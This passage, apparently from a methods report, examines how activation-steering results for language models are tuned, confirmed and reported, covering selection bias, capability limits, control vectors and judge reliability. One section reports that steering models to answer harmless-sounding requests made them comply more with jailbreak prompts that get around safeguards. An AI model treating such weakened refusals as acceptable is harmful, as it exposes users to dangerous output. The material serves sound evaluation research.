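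Da Silva and colleagues also found that how a metric is calculated can matter as much as the method. The original DoLa study treated certain raw scores as log-probabilities without normalising them, which can favour answers of a particular length. With that calculation, a measure of the probability Llama 7B gives to correct answers rose from 0.41 to 0.64. With normalised probabilities, it rose only to 0.52, about half the gain.

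### Tuning on the test data

A team can reasonably search many settings, but it matters which data it uses to choose one and whether it tells the reader how many it tried.

If a team chooses a setting on a selection set and tests it once on other questions, the final score has no selection bias, however many settings the team tried. A score on the same questions used to choose the setting is biased, but a reader who knows the number of settings and examples can estimate the possible excess. If a paper reports only that it steered layer 14 with α = 3, the reader can't tell whether the team tried one setting or 110. In the example where steering does nothing, the excess would be zero with one setting and 18 points with 110.

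A test set can also become a selection set by accident. If a team adjusts the coefficient after disappointing test results and tests again on the same questions, it is choosing between test scores. The team may have done this only twice, but colleagues may have already done it many times on the same benchmark.

Da Silva's group chose DoLa's settings by the same TruthfulQA accuracy that they reported, which should have made DoLa look better than it is. Most models still showed no improvement, and this is stronger evidence against DoLa than the same result at one fixed setting would be. An improvement found by the same procedure would be weaker evidence for DoLa, because the choice of settings could have inflated it.

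### Measuring the winner's curse

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies selection bias in prompt tuning, where a program searches for the instructions that make a model perform best. It covers 176 cases, combining eleven open models, two subjects (mathematics and law), two search programs and four search budgets. Each search produced a shortlist of prompts, which the researchers then scored on a separate pool of questions.

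The simplest report is the highest score that any prompt on the shortlist achieves on the whole pool. Zhang's group proposes a correction called SIREN:

1. Split the pool of questions at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to give each prompt a weight, with more weight for higher scores.
3. Calculate the weighted average score of the prompts on the other half.
4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results.

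No question contributes to both the weights and the score within a split. The confidence interval comes from randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times, which takes much less computation than repeating the search.

The group then checked whether each way of reporting correctly showed if the tuned prompts beat the default prompt. The highest score led to the same conclusion as their reference value in 109 of the 176 cases, and SIREN did in 167, so the two disagreed in at least 58 cases. For example, the model Yi-1.5 answered 19.6% of the mathematics questions correctly with the default prompt. After one search, the highest score was 21.4%, which suggests an improvement, while SIREN's estimate was 19.3%.

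These counts overstate the role of chance. The reference value describes the weighted shortlist, and the weights are nearly equal. For example, prompts that score 40% and 30% would get weights of 0.525 and 0.475. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which the best prompt should beat even if the scores contain no noise.

Zhang and colleagues also judged each report against the performance of the rule it describes, which for the highest score is the performance of the prompt that comes first. The conclusions from both reports were then right in 165 of the 176 cases, and the highest score was only 0.22 points too high on average.

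This second figure is probably too low, because the analysis treats the observed scores as the true ones. It includes the loss from sometimes picking the wrong prompt, max θₖ − E[θ_w] in the notation above, but omits the rest of the bias, E[X_w] − max θₖ, which is how far the winning score exceeds the best true score on average. Neither figure measures how often a reader would reach the wrong conclusion about new questions.

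The group's simulations are more informative because the true performance is known. In one, every candidate was equally good and answered 500 questions. With a single candidate, the ordinary 95% confidence interval contained the true performance 95.7% of the time. When the group took the best of 50 candidates, the interval contained it only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high. The best candidate's score exceeded its true performance by 4.3 points on average. The formula for independent scores predicts about 4.9 points, but the excess was smaller here because all the candidates answered the same questions, some of which were easier than others.

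### When one method gets more tuning

Selection bias distorts comparisons between methods the most, because the method with more candidates to choose from gains more from it. Zhang's group simulated two systems with the same true performance. System B always had 3 candidates, while System A had between 3 and 50. For each system, they reported the highest score that any of its candidates got on the same 500 questions.

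| Candidates for System A | Excess in A's score (points) | How often A appeared better |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94% |

With 50 candidates against three, A leads by only about 2.5 points on average, but it wins 94% of the time. A paper that tries 50 settings of its own method and three of a rival's would therefore nearly always report an improvement, even if the methods were equally good.

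Fresh test questions would remove this advantage but not every effect of unequal tuning, because a badly tuned baseline performs worse on new questions too. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. Their method calculates a new coefficient for each token at each layer from the activation there. They compared it with ordinary steering, which used the same vectors but one fixed coefficient for the whole model. The 11 tasks included translating into two languages, reasoning step by step and refusing toxic requests.

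They chose the fixed coefficient in two ways. In a grid search, they had the model generate answers at 20 coefficients and kept the coefficient whose answers scored best. They also adjusted the coefficient to make the model assign a higher probability to a set of example answers, the same way they trained their own method. The table gives the average score out of 100 on separate test prompts and the new method's lead over each version of the baseline.

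| Model | Contextual coefficient | Fixed, tuned on example answers | Fixed, grid search | Lead over the first baseline | Lead over the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 49.0 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 | 47.6 | 74.4 | 40.4 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 | 46.3 | 73.8 | 37.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.9 | 32.1 | 51.3 | 26.8 | 7.6 |

Both baselines use the same steering vectors, number of coefficients and test prompts. They differ only in how the coefficient is chosen, which changes the score by 16 to 28 points. Hsu and colleagues suggest that grid search does better because many different answers can be correct, while the other method pushes the model toward particular ones.

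They used the stronger baseline in their main comparisons. If they had reported only the weaker one, the lead on Llama-3.1-70B would have looked three times as large. The leads also depend on the type of vector. The figures above come from one of the three types they tested, and it was the least effective type for the fixed coefficient in three of the four models. If each method uses its best type in each model, the new method still leads, but by a smaller margin of 3.8 to 17.5 points.

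Even the grid search may not have found the best fixed coefficient. Each task had only ten training prompts for tuning, and a success rate near 50% on ten prompts has a standard error of about 16 points. With that much noise, the search will sometimes pick a poor coefficient. The test score is then an unbiased measure of that coefficient, but it understates what the best fixed coefficient can do. More prompts might have helped. The contextual method rose from 86.5 to 89.5 on Qwen2.5-7B with 450 training examples, but the group did not run the grid search on the larger sets because it required too much compute.

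Much less tuning could account for a small lead. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* compares a new method with seven others on four models. On TruthfulQA, the new method has the highest combined score for truthfulness and informativeness in every model. Its lead over the best rival is 4.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.2 in Mistral-7B, 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.3 in Falcon-7B. In the last three models, the scores of one or both methods vary between random seeds by at least as much as the lead.

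The method also has an optional gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. With the gate on, changing one of its parameters from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the score in Mistral-7B from 59.2 to 64.5. This 5.3-point gain is more than four times the new method's lead over the best rival, so a reader needs to know how carefully the researchers tuned each method. The best rival was also chosen from seven using noisy scores, which makes the comparison slightly harder for the new method to win.

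### When too little tuning is the larger error

Researchers should not respond to selection bias by tuning less. Testing every method at one default setting avoids the bias, but the default may suit some methods much better than others. The gap between Hsu's two baselines is larger than the selection bias in most of the examples above. Wu and colleagues also found that more concepts passed their tests when they tuned the layer and dose for each model than when they used the same values for all five.

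The bias may also be small. With ten effectively independent settings and 5,000 examples, choosing the best setting inflates the reported effect by at most about 1.1 points on average, and many reported steering effects are far larger. In Raj's experiments, the gains on the selection data closely matched those on held-out data.

When two methods search the same grid on the same questions, some of the bias cancels in the comparison between them. Ye and colleagues found that vectors from the last token of the prompt had a success rate 0.278 higher than vectors averaged over the answer when the same questions were used to choose and test the settings. With separate questions, the average advantage across their three models was 0.255. The success rates themselves may have been more inflated than the difference between them.

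Whether selection bias could explain a gain therefore depends on the size of the gain. Selection bias could account for all of a 5-point gain found by testing 110 settings on 50 questions, but it can't account for most of a 40-point gain found by testing 20 settings on 500 questions.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is a confirmation set, although it uses up questions that could have helped the team choose a better setting. The estimate is still noisy, since a rate near 50% measured on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points. A confirmation set also can't correct for a poorly tuned baseline, or for leaving out a behaviour after a disappointing confirmation score.

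When there are too few questions to set many aside, the team can use nested resampling, which means repeatedly splitting the questions, choosing the best setting on one part and scoring that setting on the other. In the example where steering does nothing, a split leaves 25 questions for choosing among the 110 settings. With so few questions, the winner scores about 75% on them, which overstates its accuracy by more than before. Its expected score on the other 25 questions is 50%, which matches its true accuracy.

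If the team has run a complete grid and saved the score for every question, it can repeat the selection on each split from the saved scores, without generating new answers. An adaptive search takes more computation because the team has to repeat the whole search within each split. Zhang's group did this for one model and one subject, repeating a complete prompt search 20 times.

Nested resampling measures how well the procedure of searching and choosing works on average. The chosen setting may differ between splits, so the result isn't an estimate for one particular setting. Its confidence intervals can also be unreliable when two settings are nearly tied. In another of Zhang's simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in as few as 89.8% of trials when a single winner was chosen in each split. Weighting the candidates smoothly kept that figure between 93.7% and 96.0%.

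Equal tuning budgets make comparisons fairer, but the team has to decide what to equalise. Hsu's baseline received far more computing time than the contextual method, even though its grid search tested only 20 coefficients. On Qwen2.5-7B, the search took 3,623 seconds per task, while training the contextual method took 168. Equal numbers of settings can also be unfair if one method has more parameters or needs a wider range. For a third method, which can only reduce its coefficient on each prompt, Hsu's group tested 40 values over a range twice as wide. A sensible rule is to give each method the same selection questions and a similar amount of computation, and to extend any search whose best setting lies at the edge of its range. Equal budgets don't remove the inflation from choosing the best setting, so the team still needs to score that setting on fresh questions.

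Reporting the whole grid lets readers judge how much the result depends on the chosen setting, although it doesn't correct the estimate. Readers can see whether neighbouring settings do almost as well as the best one, and can compare methods by their median scores as well as their highest. If the team also publishes the score for every question at each setting, other researchers can calculate the correlations between settings and do the nested resampling themselves.

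A confirmation set is the best choice for supporting a claim about one steering setting, if the team has enough questions to set some aside. To claim that one method beats another, the team also needs to tune both methods with similar effort, because a badly tuned baseline will still be at a disadvantage on fresh questions.

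## Fixing a setting and confirming its effect

A confirmation set supports a claim about one setting only if the team finishes making choices before it looks at the results. The team needs a rule for choosing one setting from the selection data, even when the setting with the largest gain also damages the model. Raj gives a complete example of such a rule. He steered four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to increase or decrease seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

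### Choosing a coefficient under a capability limit

Raj chose the layer from behavioural data alone. At each layer he searched, he added the largest gain from a positive coefficient to the largest gain from a negative one, and kept the layer with the highest total. After choosing the layer, he measured how each coefficient there affected accuracy on his three capability benchmarks.

Let G(α) be the gain in the intended direction, and let Lₖ(α) be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. The worst of these bounds is the capability margin:

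C(α) = minₖ Lₖ(α)

If ε is the largest loss the experimenter will accept, the rule is to choose the α with the largest G(α) for which

C(α) ≥ −ε

The candidates include α = 0, so the model stays unsteered if no other coefficient is both useful and acceptable. Raj applied the rule with limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

The team that fitted the response surface can use the same rule. Suppose the team fixes layer 14, where the fitted gain peaks at a dose of 0.22, and tests the model on general knowledge and mathematics. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the lower bound in brackets.

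| Dose | Gain | General knowledge | Mathematics | Capability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 19.0 | −0.3 (−1.2) | −0.4 (−1.6) | −1.6 |
| 0.16 | 25.0 | −0.6 (−1.6) | −1.0 (−2.3) | −2.3 |
| 0.19 | 27.5 | −0.9 (−2.0) | −1.4 (−2.8) | −2.8 |
| 0.22 | 28.4 | −1.3 (−2.5) | −2.2 (−3.8) | −3.8 |

The team rejects the strongest dose, 0.22, because the true loss in mathematics could plausibly be 3.8 points, which is over the 3-point limit, even though both observed losses are under it. The team chooses 0.19 instead, where the gain is only 0.9 points smaller. With a limit of 5 points, the team could use 0.22, and with a limit of 1 point, it would not steer the model at all.

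Raj chose the layer first, so he did not optimize layer and coefficient jointly under the limit. In the invented example, steering at another layer might gain 20 points with almost no loss in capability. That layer would be the best choice under a limit of 1 point, but the team would already have ruled it out. So when Raj's rule leaves a model unsteered, the result applies only to the coefficients tested at the layer he chose.

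A joint search over layers and coefficients would require many more answers. Raj's selection benchmarks contain 4,418 questions, so testing eight nonzero coefficients takes about 35,000 answers at one layer and 318,000 at nine. A compromise that requires fewer answers is to measure capability only at the two or three layers with the largest gains.

### How the frozen settings did on new questions

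After choosing a setting, Raj froze it and tested it on new behavioural and capability questions. It passed the behavioural test if the whole 95% interval for the gain was above zero. It passed the capability test if the lower bound on every benchmark again stayed within the limit. He did not replace any setting that failed.

The rule selected 109 different nonzero settings across the three limits. Their mean behavioural gain was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the new data. These gains are changes in the probability of the matching answer, so 0.124 is about 12 percentage points. Selection bias was small here, probably because many settings had clear effects and neighbouring coefficients gave similar results.

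Capability was harder to confirm:

| Permitted loss | Left unsteered | Nonzero settings | Passed both tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings passed the behavioural test, so nearly all the failures were on capability. Many of the settings that failed may have been harmless. Suppose steering leaves a model's true accuracy unchanged but changes whether it is right on 8% of the questions, half in each direction. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of the change is 0.73 points. The observed change must be at least +0.43 points to keep the lower bound above −1, which happens 28% of the time on one benchmark and only about 2% of the time on all three of three independent benchmarks. With a 3-point limit, the same setting would pass all three 95%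 of the time.

Raj acknowledges that random error may explain some of the failures at 1 point. The calculation also suggests why a setting can pass on the selection data and then fail on new questions. Under a tight limit, many settings need a lucky capability score to be selected, and that luck doesn't carry over. Enforcing a 1-point limit requires much larger benchmarks.

Passing these tests did not protect other abilities. On the GSM8K problems, the settings chosen under the 3-point limit lost 10.24 points on average. Most of the individual intervals included zero, but this is weak evidence of safety because each was based on only 64 problems. If steering changed the outcome on 30% of the problems, the interval would extend about 13 points either side of the estimate. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.6% on average and generally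 rose more at higher relative doses (rank correlation 0.82). The benchmarks that limit the choice of coefficient should therefore cover every ability that matters for the intended use.

### Testing whether the direction matters

A confirmed gain shows that the intervention works, but almost any strong disturbance might have had the same effect. To attribute the gain to the steering vector's direction, the experimenter has to compare that vector with others at the same fixed setting. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* sets a demanding standard for concepts such as Paris and Tokyo. The Paris vector should make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, the Tokyo vector should do the reverse, and random vectors should do neither.

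Raj used three kinds of control, with 20 vectors of each kind per setting:

- **Random vectors of equal length** show whether any addition of that size would have the same effect.
- **Shuffled-label vectors** come from the same construction pairs, but the experimenter swaps the two labels in each pair with probability one half before averaging. Raj then rescaled the result to the steering vector's length.
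- **Random vectors matched on output divergence** change the model's output on unrelated prompts by about as much as the steering vector does.

The last of these controls is useful because two vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. Raj measured the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the unsteered next-token probabilities p and the steered ones q:

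KL = Σₜ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t))

If steering changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.085. Raj adjusted each random vector's coefficient until its average divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours was within 10% of the steering vector's. This succeeded for 94.7% of the random vectors.

All three kinds of control had mean gains close to zero. Raj also counted the settings at which the steering vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls:

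| Control | Settings where the steering vector did better |
|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 105 of 109 |
| Random, matched on KL | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 79 of 109 |

The type of control matters. In Llama 3.1, the steering vector exceeded the threshold for random vectors at 29 of 32 settings, but the threshold for shuffled labels at only 17. With only 20 controls per setting, these counts are descriptive and are not significance tests.

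*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives a clearer example of a random control that is too easy to beat. It compared function vectors, which come from worked examples of a task, with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the correct task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, while the four alternatives ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In Qwen, the correct vector scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three structured alternatives scored between 0.612 and 0.665. If the random vector had been the only control, the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task.

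### When shuffled labels preserve the direction

Shuffled labels have a different weakness, because the resulting vector can still point in nearly the same direction as the original. Luo, Liang and Xuan (*SteerCheck*, 2026) measured how often this happens. They steered Qwen3-14B at layer 28 with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, and compared it with 960 control directions. They chose the coefficient for every direction to give a KL divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts, without using the behavioural scores.

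The steering vector raised the logit difference by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. The table compares this increase with the three families of controls. The p-values account for testing three families, and the threshold was set in advance at 0.01.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of their effects | Controls that beat the steering vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
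|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Random combinations of the eight main directions of variation in the activations | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Sign-randomized directions are the same as shuffled-label vectors, since swapping the labels in a pair reverses the sign of its difference. The steering vector outperformed both kinds of random direction, but its advantage over the sign-randomized ones narrowly missed the threshold for significance. It would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

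The similarity between the sign-randomized directions and the steering vector explains much of this result. A quarter of these directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and the four that beat it had cosines from 0.80 to 0.93, so those four controls were close copies of the vector they were meant to be compared with.

The three invented construction pairs from the start of the report show how this happens. Their differences are (5, 3), (1, 6) and (3, 3), and the steering vector is their mean, (3, 4). Reversing only the last pair gives a mean of (1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the steering vector. Reversing only the first gives a cosine of 0.69, and reversing only the second gives 0.60. There are eight assignments in total. One leaves the steering vector unchanged, and the remaining four produce the negatives of the vectors already described. After rescaling to equal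 length, half of the shuffled vectors would therefore steer in broadly the intended direction.

Real activations have thousands of components, so the overlap is usually smaller, but adding more pairs doesn't remove it. Let dᵢ be the difference for pair i and u the steering vector scaled to length one. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = √(Σᵢ (dᵢ · u)²) / √(Σᵢ ‖dᵢ‖²)

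A is the typical size of a difference along the steering direction u, divided by the typical total length of a difference. With random signs, the component along u and the vector's total length both shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so their ratio stays about the same. In the experiment, A was 0.606 and the measured standard deviation was 0.577. Any team that uses shuffled labels can report both quantities without running the model again, because they need only the stored activations.

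The failed comparison therefore narrows the claim about the steering vector but doesn't refute it. The vector's direction clearly matters, because reversing it changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, while random directions averaged only 1.12. But the experiment doesn't show that this particular direction is special. When Luo and colleagues grouped all the controls by their cosine similarity to the steering vector, those near 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 had 85%. The results support the narrower claim that a broad range of directions around the steering vector reduces sycophancy on this measure. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

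A stricter part of the planned test required the steering vector to beat the controls on the questions where it worked worst. The vector failed this part against all three families of controls. Luo and colleagues had not established how large an effect this part could detect, so they treat the failure as missing evidence. Vectors for continuing English text in French later passed a complete test of this kind in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so passing is possible.

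The same study also checked whether steering had just made the model disagree with everyone, which can make a model look less sycophantic. The group wrote two versions of a prompt for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, so all four would have passed a test that included only mistaken users. But in three of the cases, steering lowered that score by more than the permitted amount when the user was right.

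### From multiple choice to free text

A frozen setting can pass every multiple-choice test and still have a different effect when the model writes full answers. Raj tested this with 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, using the settings chosen under the 3-point limit. A judge model rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without information about how he had steered it. The table gives the average over the four models.

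| Behaviour | Steered to decrease it | Unsteered | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering could reduce refusals but not increase them, and hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered.

These averages also leave out some of the worst outputs. Raj excluded 12 of the 288 sets of three responses because at least one response was unfinished at 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, where 7 of 24 responses steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered toward hallucination hit that limit. Removing the whole set keeps the comparison balanced, but the averages then cover only prompts on which the steered model finished its response.

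Gao and colleagues found a different pattern when they applied published steering vectors for the same three behaviours to two Llama 2 models. In free text, the vectors increased hallucination by 1.60 points on the judges' scale and sycophancy by 1.11, but left refusal about the same (−0.13, 95% interval −0.54 to 0.18). In multiple choice, the refusal score had risen substantially, while the sycophancy score had moved slightly in the wrong direction. Anyone choosing between these two vectors by their multiple-choice results would therefore have picked the one that was less effective in free text. In both studies, steering toward sycophancy worked in free text and steering toward refusal didn't, but the results for hallucination differed. The studies used different models and steering strengths, and either could explain the difference.

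A setting's effect can also change with the writing task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned vectors for writing styles in one context and then used them for summaries and emails. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models tested, while a tweet-like style became much stronger. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research, tested them on the other topic, and found partial transfer. In the nine cases with a clear gain on the original topic, a median of 46.5% of the gain carried over. A team that plans to use a setting for emails should confirm its effect on email-writing prompts.

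Free text also makes the result depend on the judge. Luo and colleagues had three people rate 1,368 responses and compared the consensus with an automatic judge, Gemma 3 27B. They had required a macro-F1 (the average F1 across label types) of at least 0.80, but the judge reached only 0.562 and failed completely on at least one important type. So they kept the human ratings as the main evidence and treated the judge's 246,528 labels as exploratory.

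A simple agreement rate could have hidden this problem. The human raters marked 1,141 of the responses as factually correct, so a judge that called every response correct would have agreed with them 83% of the time. Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones, and here the rare labels included the factual errors that steering was supposed to prevent.

According to the human ratings, steering made DeepSeek give the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong. In Qwen the increase was only 1.6 points, with a lower confidence bound well below zero, even though Qwen had done better on the multiple-choice measures. Gao's group also checked its judges against people on 180 responses and found a correlation of 0.93. Raj did not check his judge against people, so his free-text results are less certain.

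### Side effects under changed conditions

Benchmarks of general ability may miss damage to behaviours closely related to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied models that refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous, such as one for help making a realistic prop knife. Steering should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé also tested whether the steered model still refused the harmful requests after they added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

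The study compared five methods on four models. In the version reported here, the examples used to build the vector included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vector would preserve those refusals. The coefficient was the one that best separated the two kinds of request on validation data. The table gives the percentages before and after steering with difference-in-means vectors.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses with a jailbreak |
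|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Responses to ordinary harmful requests became at most 8 points less safe, and in Gemma they became safer. With a jailbreak, safety fell by 15 to 28 points. These vectors had little effect on general knowledge and mathematics scores, so a capability limit like Raj's would probably not have caught the problem.

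Goyal and Daumé suggest that a vector encouraging answers to harmless requests may also encourage answers to harmful requests with a jailbreak, because the models' activations for the two are close. Their evidence, a plot of the two main directions of variation in the activations, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

They found the same pattern when they instead steered models to rely on a supplied passage even if it contradicted what the models had learned in training. With difference-in-means vectors, accuracy on questions without a passage changed by between −5 and +2 points, but accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points when the passage was irrelevant. For a question about who won a basketball championship in 1994, an irrelevant passage might name the 1996 winner. In Qwen, accuracy with such passages fell from 25% to 4%. Across all five methods and four models, the drop with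 irrelevant passages was between 10 and 25 points.

Before confirmation, a team should decide which related behaviours steering must preserve, and test them under the conditions most likely to break them. Goyal and Daumé warn against relying on jailbreaks to tune the vector, because it may then work only against those attacks. If a team tunes on some jailbreaks, it should keep entirely different ones for confirmation.

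### After a failed confirmation

Suppose the team in the example fixes the layer at 14 and the dose at 0.19, along with the vector, the prompts, the decoding settings, the judge and the rules for passing. On 400 confirmation questions, steering raises the share of answers that admit uncertainty from 30% to 55%. It makes 116 answers start admitting uncertainty and 16 stop, so the gain has a standard error of 2.6 points and a 95% interval from 20 to 30 points. The team should report the 25-point gain measured here, instead of the 27.5 points predicted from the selection data.

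On new mathematics questions, accuracy falls by 1.9 points, and the lower bound on the change is −3.4, so the setting fails the 3-point limit. The team can still claim the gain in admitting uncertainty, but it has to report that it could not confirm that the loss in accuracy is within the limit. It also can't claim that the loss exceeds 3 points, since the best estimate is 1.9.

If the team responds by trying a dose of 0.16 or moving the limit to 4 points, it needs fresh questions to confirm the new choice, because the old questions are now selection data. It can use everything it has learned to make that choice.

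A team can plan in advance to test several settings. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that a candidate setting's true loss exceeds the limit, and accepts the setting only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Testing many settings increases the chance of accepting a bad one by luck. One remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of settings, so testing four doses at an overall error rate of 5% means testing each at 1.25%.

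Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. Before seeing the confirmation data, the team lists the doses in order, usually from safest to riskiest. It then tests each one at the full error rate and stops at the first failure. In the example, the team could have planned to test 0.12, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.22 in that order. If the first two had passed and 0.19 had failed, it could have claimed that 0.16 was within the limit without collecting more data, but it could not have gone on to test 0.22. If 0.12 had failed, it would have left the model unsteered.

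The guarantee covers only the quantity the team tested, here the loss of capability. If the team then picks the accepted dose with the largest observed gain, that gain is still subject to selection bias. The team can avoid this by committing in advance to the last dose that passes, because the choice then depends only on the capability questions. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) extends the method to problems like Raj's, which have several limits and a further quantity to maximise.

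Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, note that an ordinary search offers no such guarantee. Raj's selection step has this weakness because he compared several coefficients without correcting for how many he tried. The frozen settings are credible because of his separate confirmation test.

If the behavioural gain doesn't appear, the team has to consider whether its test was sensitive enough. An interval from −1 to 2 points rules out a large effect, but one from −5 to 15 doesn't. Luo and colleagues recommend checking the test's sensitivity by steering with artificial vectors whose alignment with the behaviour is known, to find how much alignment the test needs to detect an effect. They also published an earlier planned study in which both effects had the opposite sign to the one expected, and kept its data separate from the later experiments.

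## What to report so that steering results can be compared

The team in the example has confirmed a gain of 25 points, along with a loss in mathematics that may exceed its limit. Another team can compare its results with these only if it knows how the first team built the intervention, scored the answers and chose the setting. Existing standards cover much of this, but few require teams to report how many settings they tried in total.

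### Four properties of a useful evaluation

An early proposal came from Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They wanted steering evaluations to have four properties:

- The evaluation uses open-ended text, since that is how people use the model.
- It takes account of the model's token probabilities as well as the text it happened to write.
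- Its scores are comparable across behaviours.
- It includes an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

One of their examples illustrates the second property. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward short-sighted choices and gave it a choice between a new car now and a better one in a year. Its answer was to wait, so steering seemed to have failed. But at the word that determined the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so a different random seed could have reversed it.

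Pres and colleagues tested steering with 50 prompts per behaviour, each with one prepared answer that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. They measured how steering changed the likelihood of each answer. Steering toward short-sightedness made both kinds of answer less likely, and the results for corrigibility were erratic. They concluded that some interventions work less well than earlier papers had reported.

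GPT-4 wrote the prepared answers, so the test doesn't show what the steered model would have written on its own. The group also took the layer from earlier work and used only one multiplier for the contrastive vectors, so other settings might have worked better. The four properties don't cover how a team chooses its setting.

### What conference checklists require

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that appears with the paper. Authors must state whether they have specified both their hyperparameters and how they chose them. They can truthfully answer yes without saying how many settings they tried.

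*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports more than this for one experiment. The experiment used multiple-choice questions to compare difference-in-means steering with the paper's own method, which calculates a separate steering direction for each activation. The paper lists all the values tried, which were two layers and 88 strengths, or 176 settings for each method.

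The full list lets a reader check whether both methods had a fair search. The two methods measure strength in different units. The selected difference-in-means strengths were all 5 or lower, while the new method's were between 250 and 435 wherever it had a clear effect. The list has 22 values in the lower range and 21 in the higher one, so the search tried about the same number of strengths where each method worked best. For the jailbreak experiments, the appendix gives the selected layers and strengths but not the grid they came from, so a reader can't check whether that search was fair.

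NeurIPS also asks whether a paper reports suitable error bars and tells authors to state which sources of variation the bars cover. Four steering papers answer yes, with different justifications. The justification in *Angular Steering* (2025) only repeats the question. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites the number of conditions in its sweeps and a check with a larger sample. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* cites variation over three random seeds. Abdullaev and colleagues cite variation between construction pairs in a side experiment.

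None of these justifications covers the uncertainty that comes from the choice of evaluation prompts. In the main jailbreak comparison by Abdullaev's group, the new method succeeded on 96 of 100 prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, and difference-in-means steering on 91. The group reports no error bars because both methods give the same answers every time. But another 100 prompts would give different scores. The standard error of the 5-point gap is between 2.2 and 3.6 points, depending on how often the two methods failed on the same prompts, so chance could explain much of the gap.

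Other checklists cover the search in more detail. AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for its 2023 AI conference, includes the number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter and the criterion for choosing among them. IJCAI's *Reproducibility* guidelines, for another AI conference, include the same item, but authors don't have to submit the form. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* and ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 computational linguistics conference, both include the exact number of training and evaluation runs. ACL's checklist also requires a validation score for every test score and an explanation of any excluded data.

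The total number of runs is more informative than the number of values tried for each hyperparameter. With 30 layers and ten coefficients, a team tests 300 settings if it tries every combination, but only about 40 if it chooses the layer first and then tunes the coefficient.

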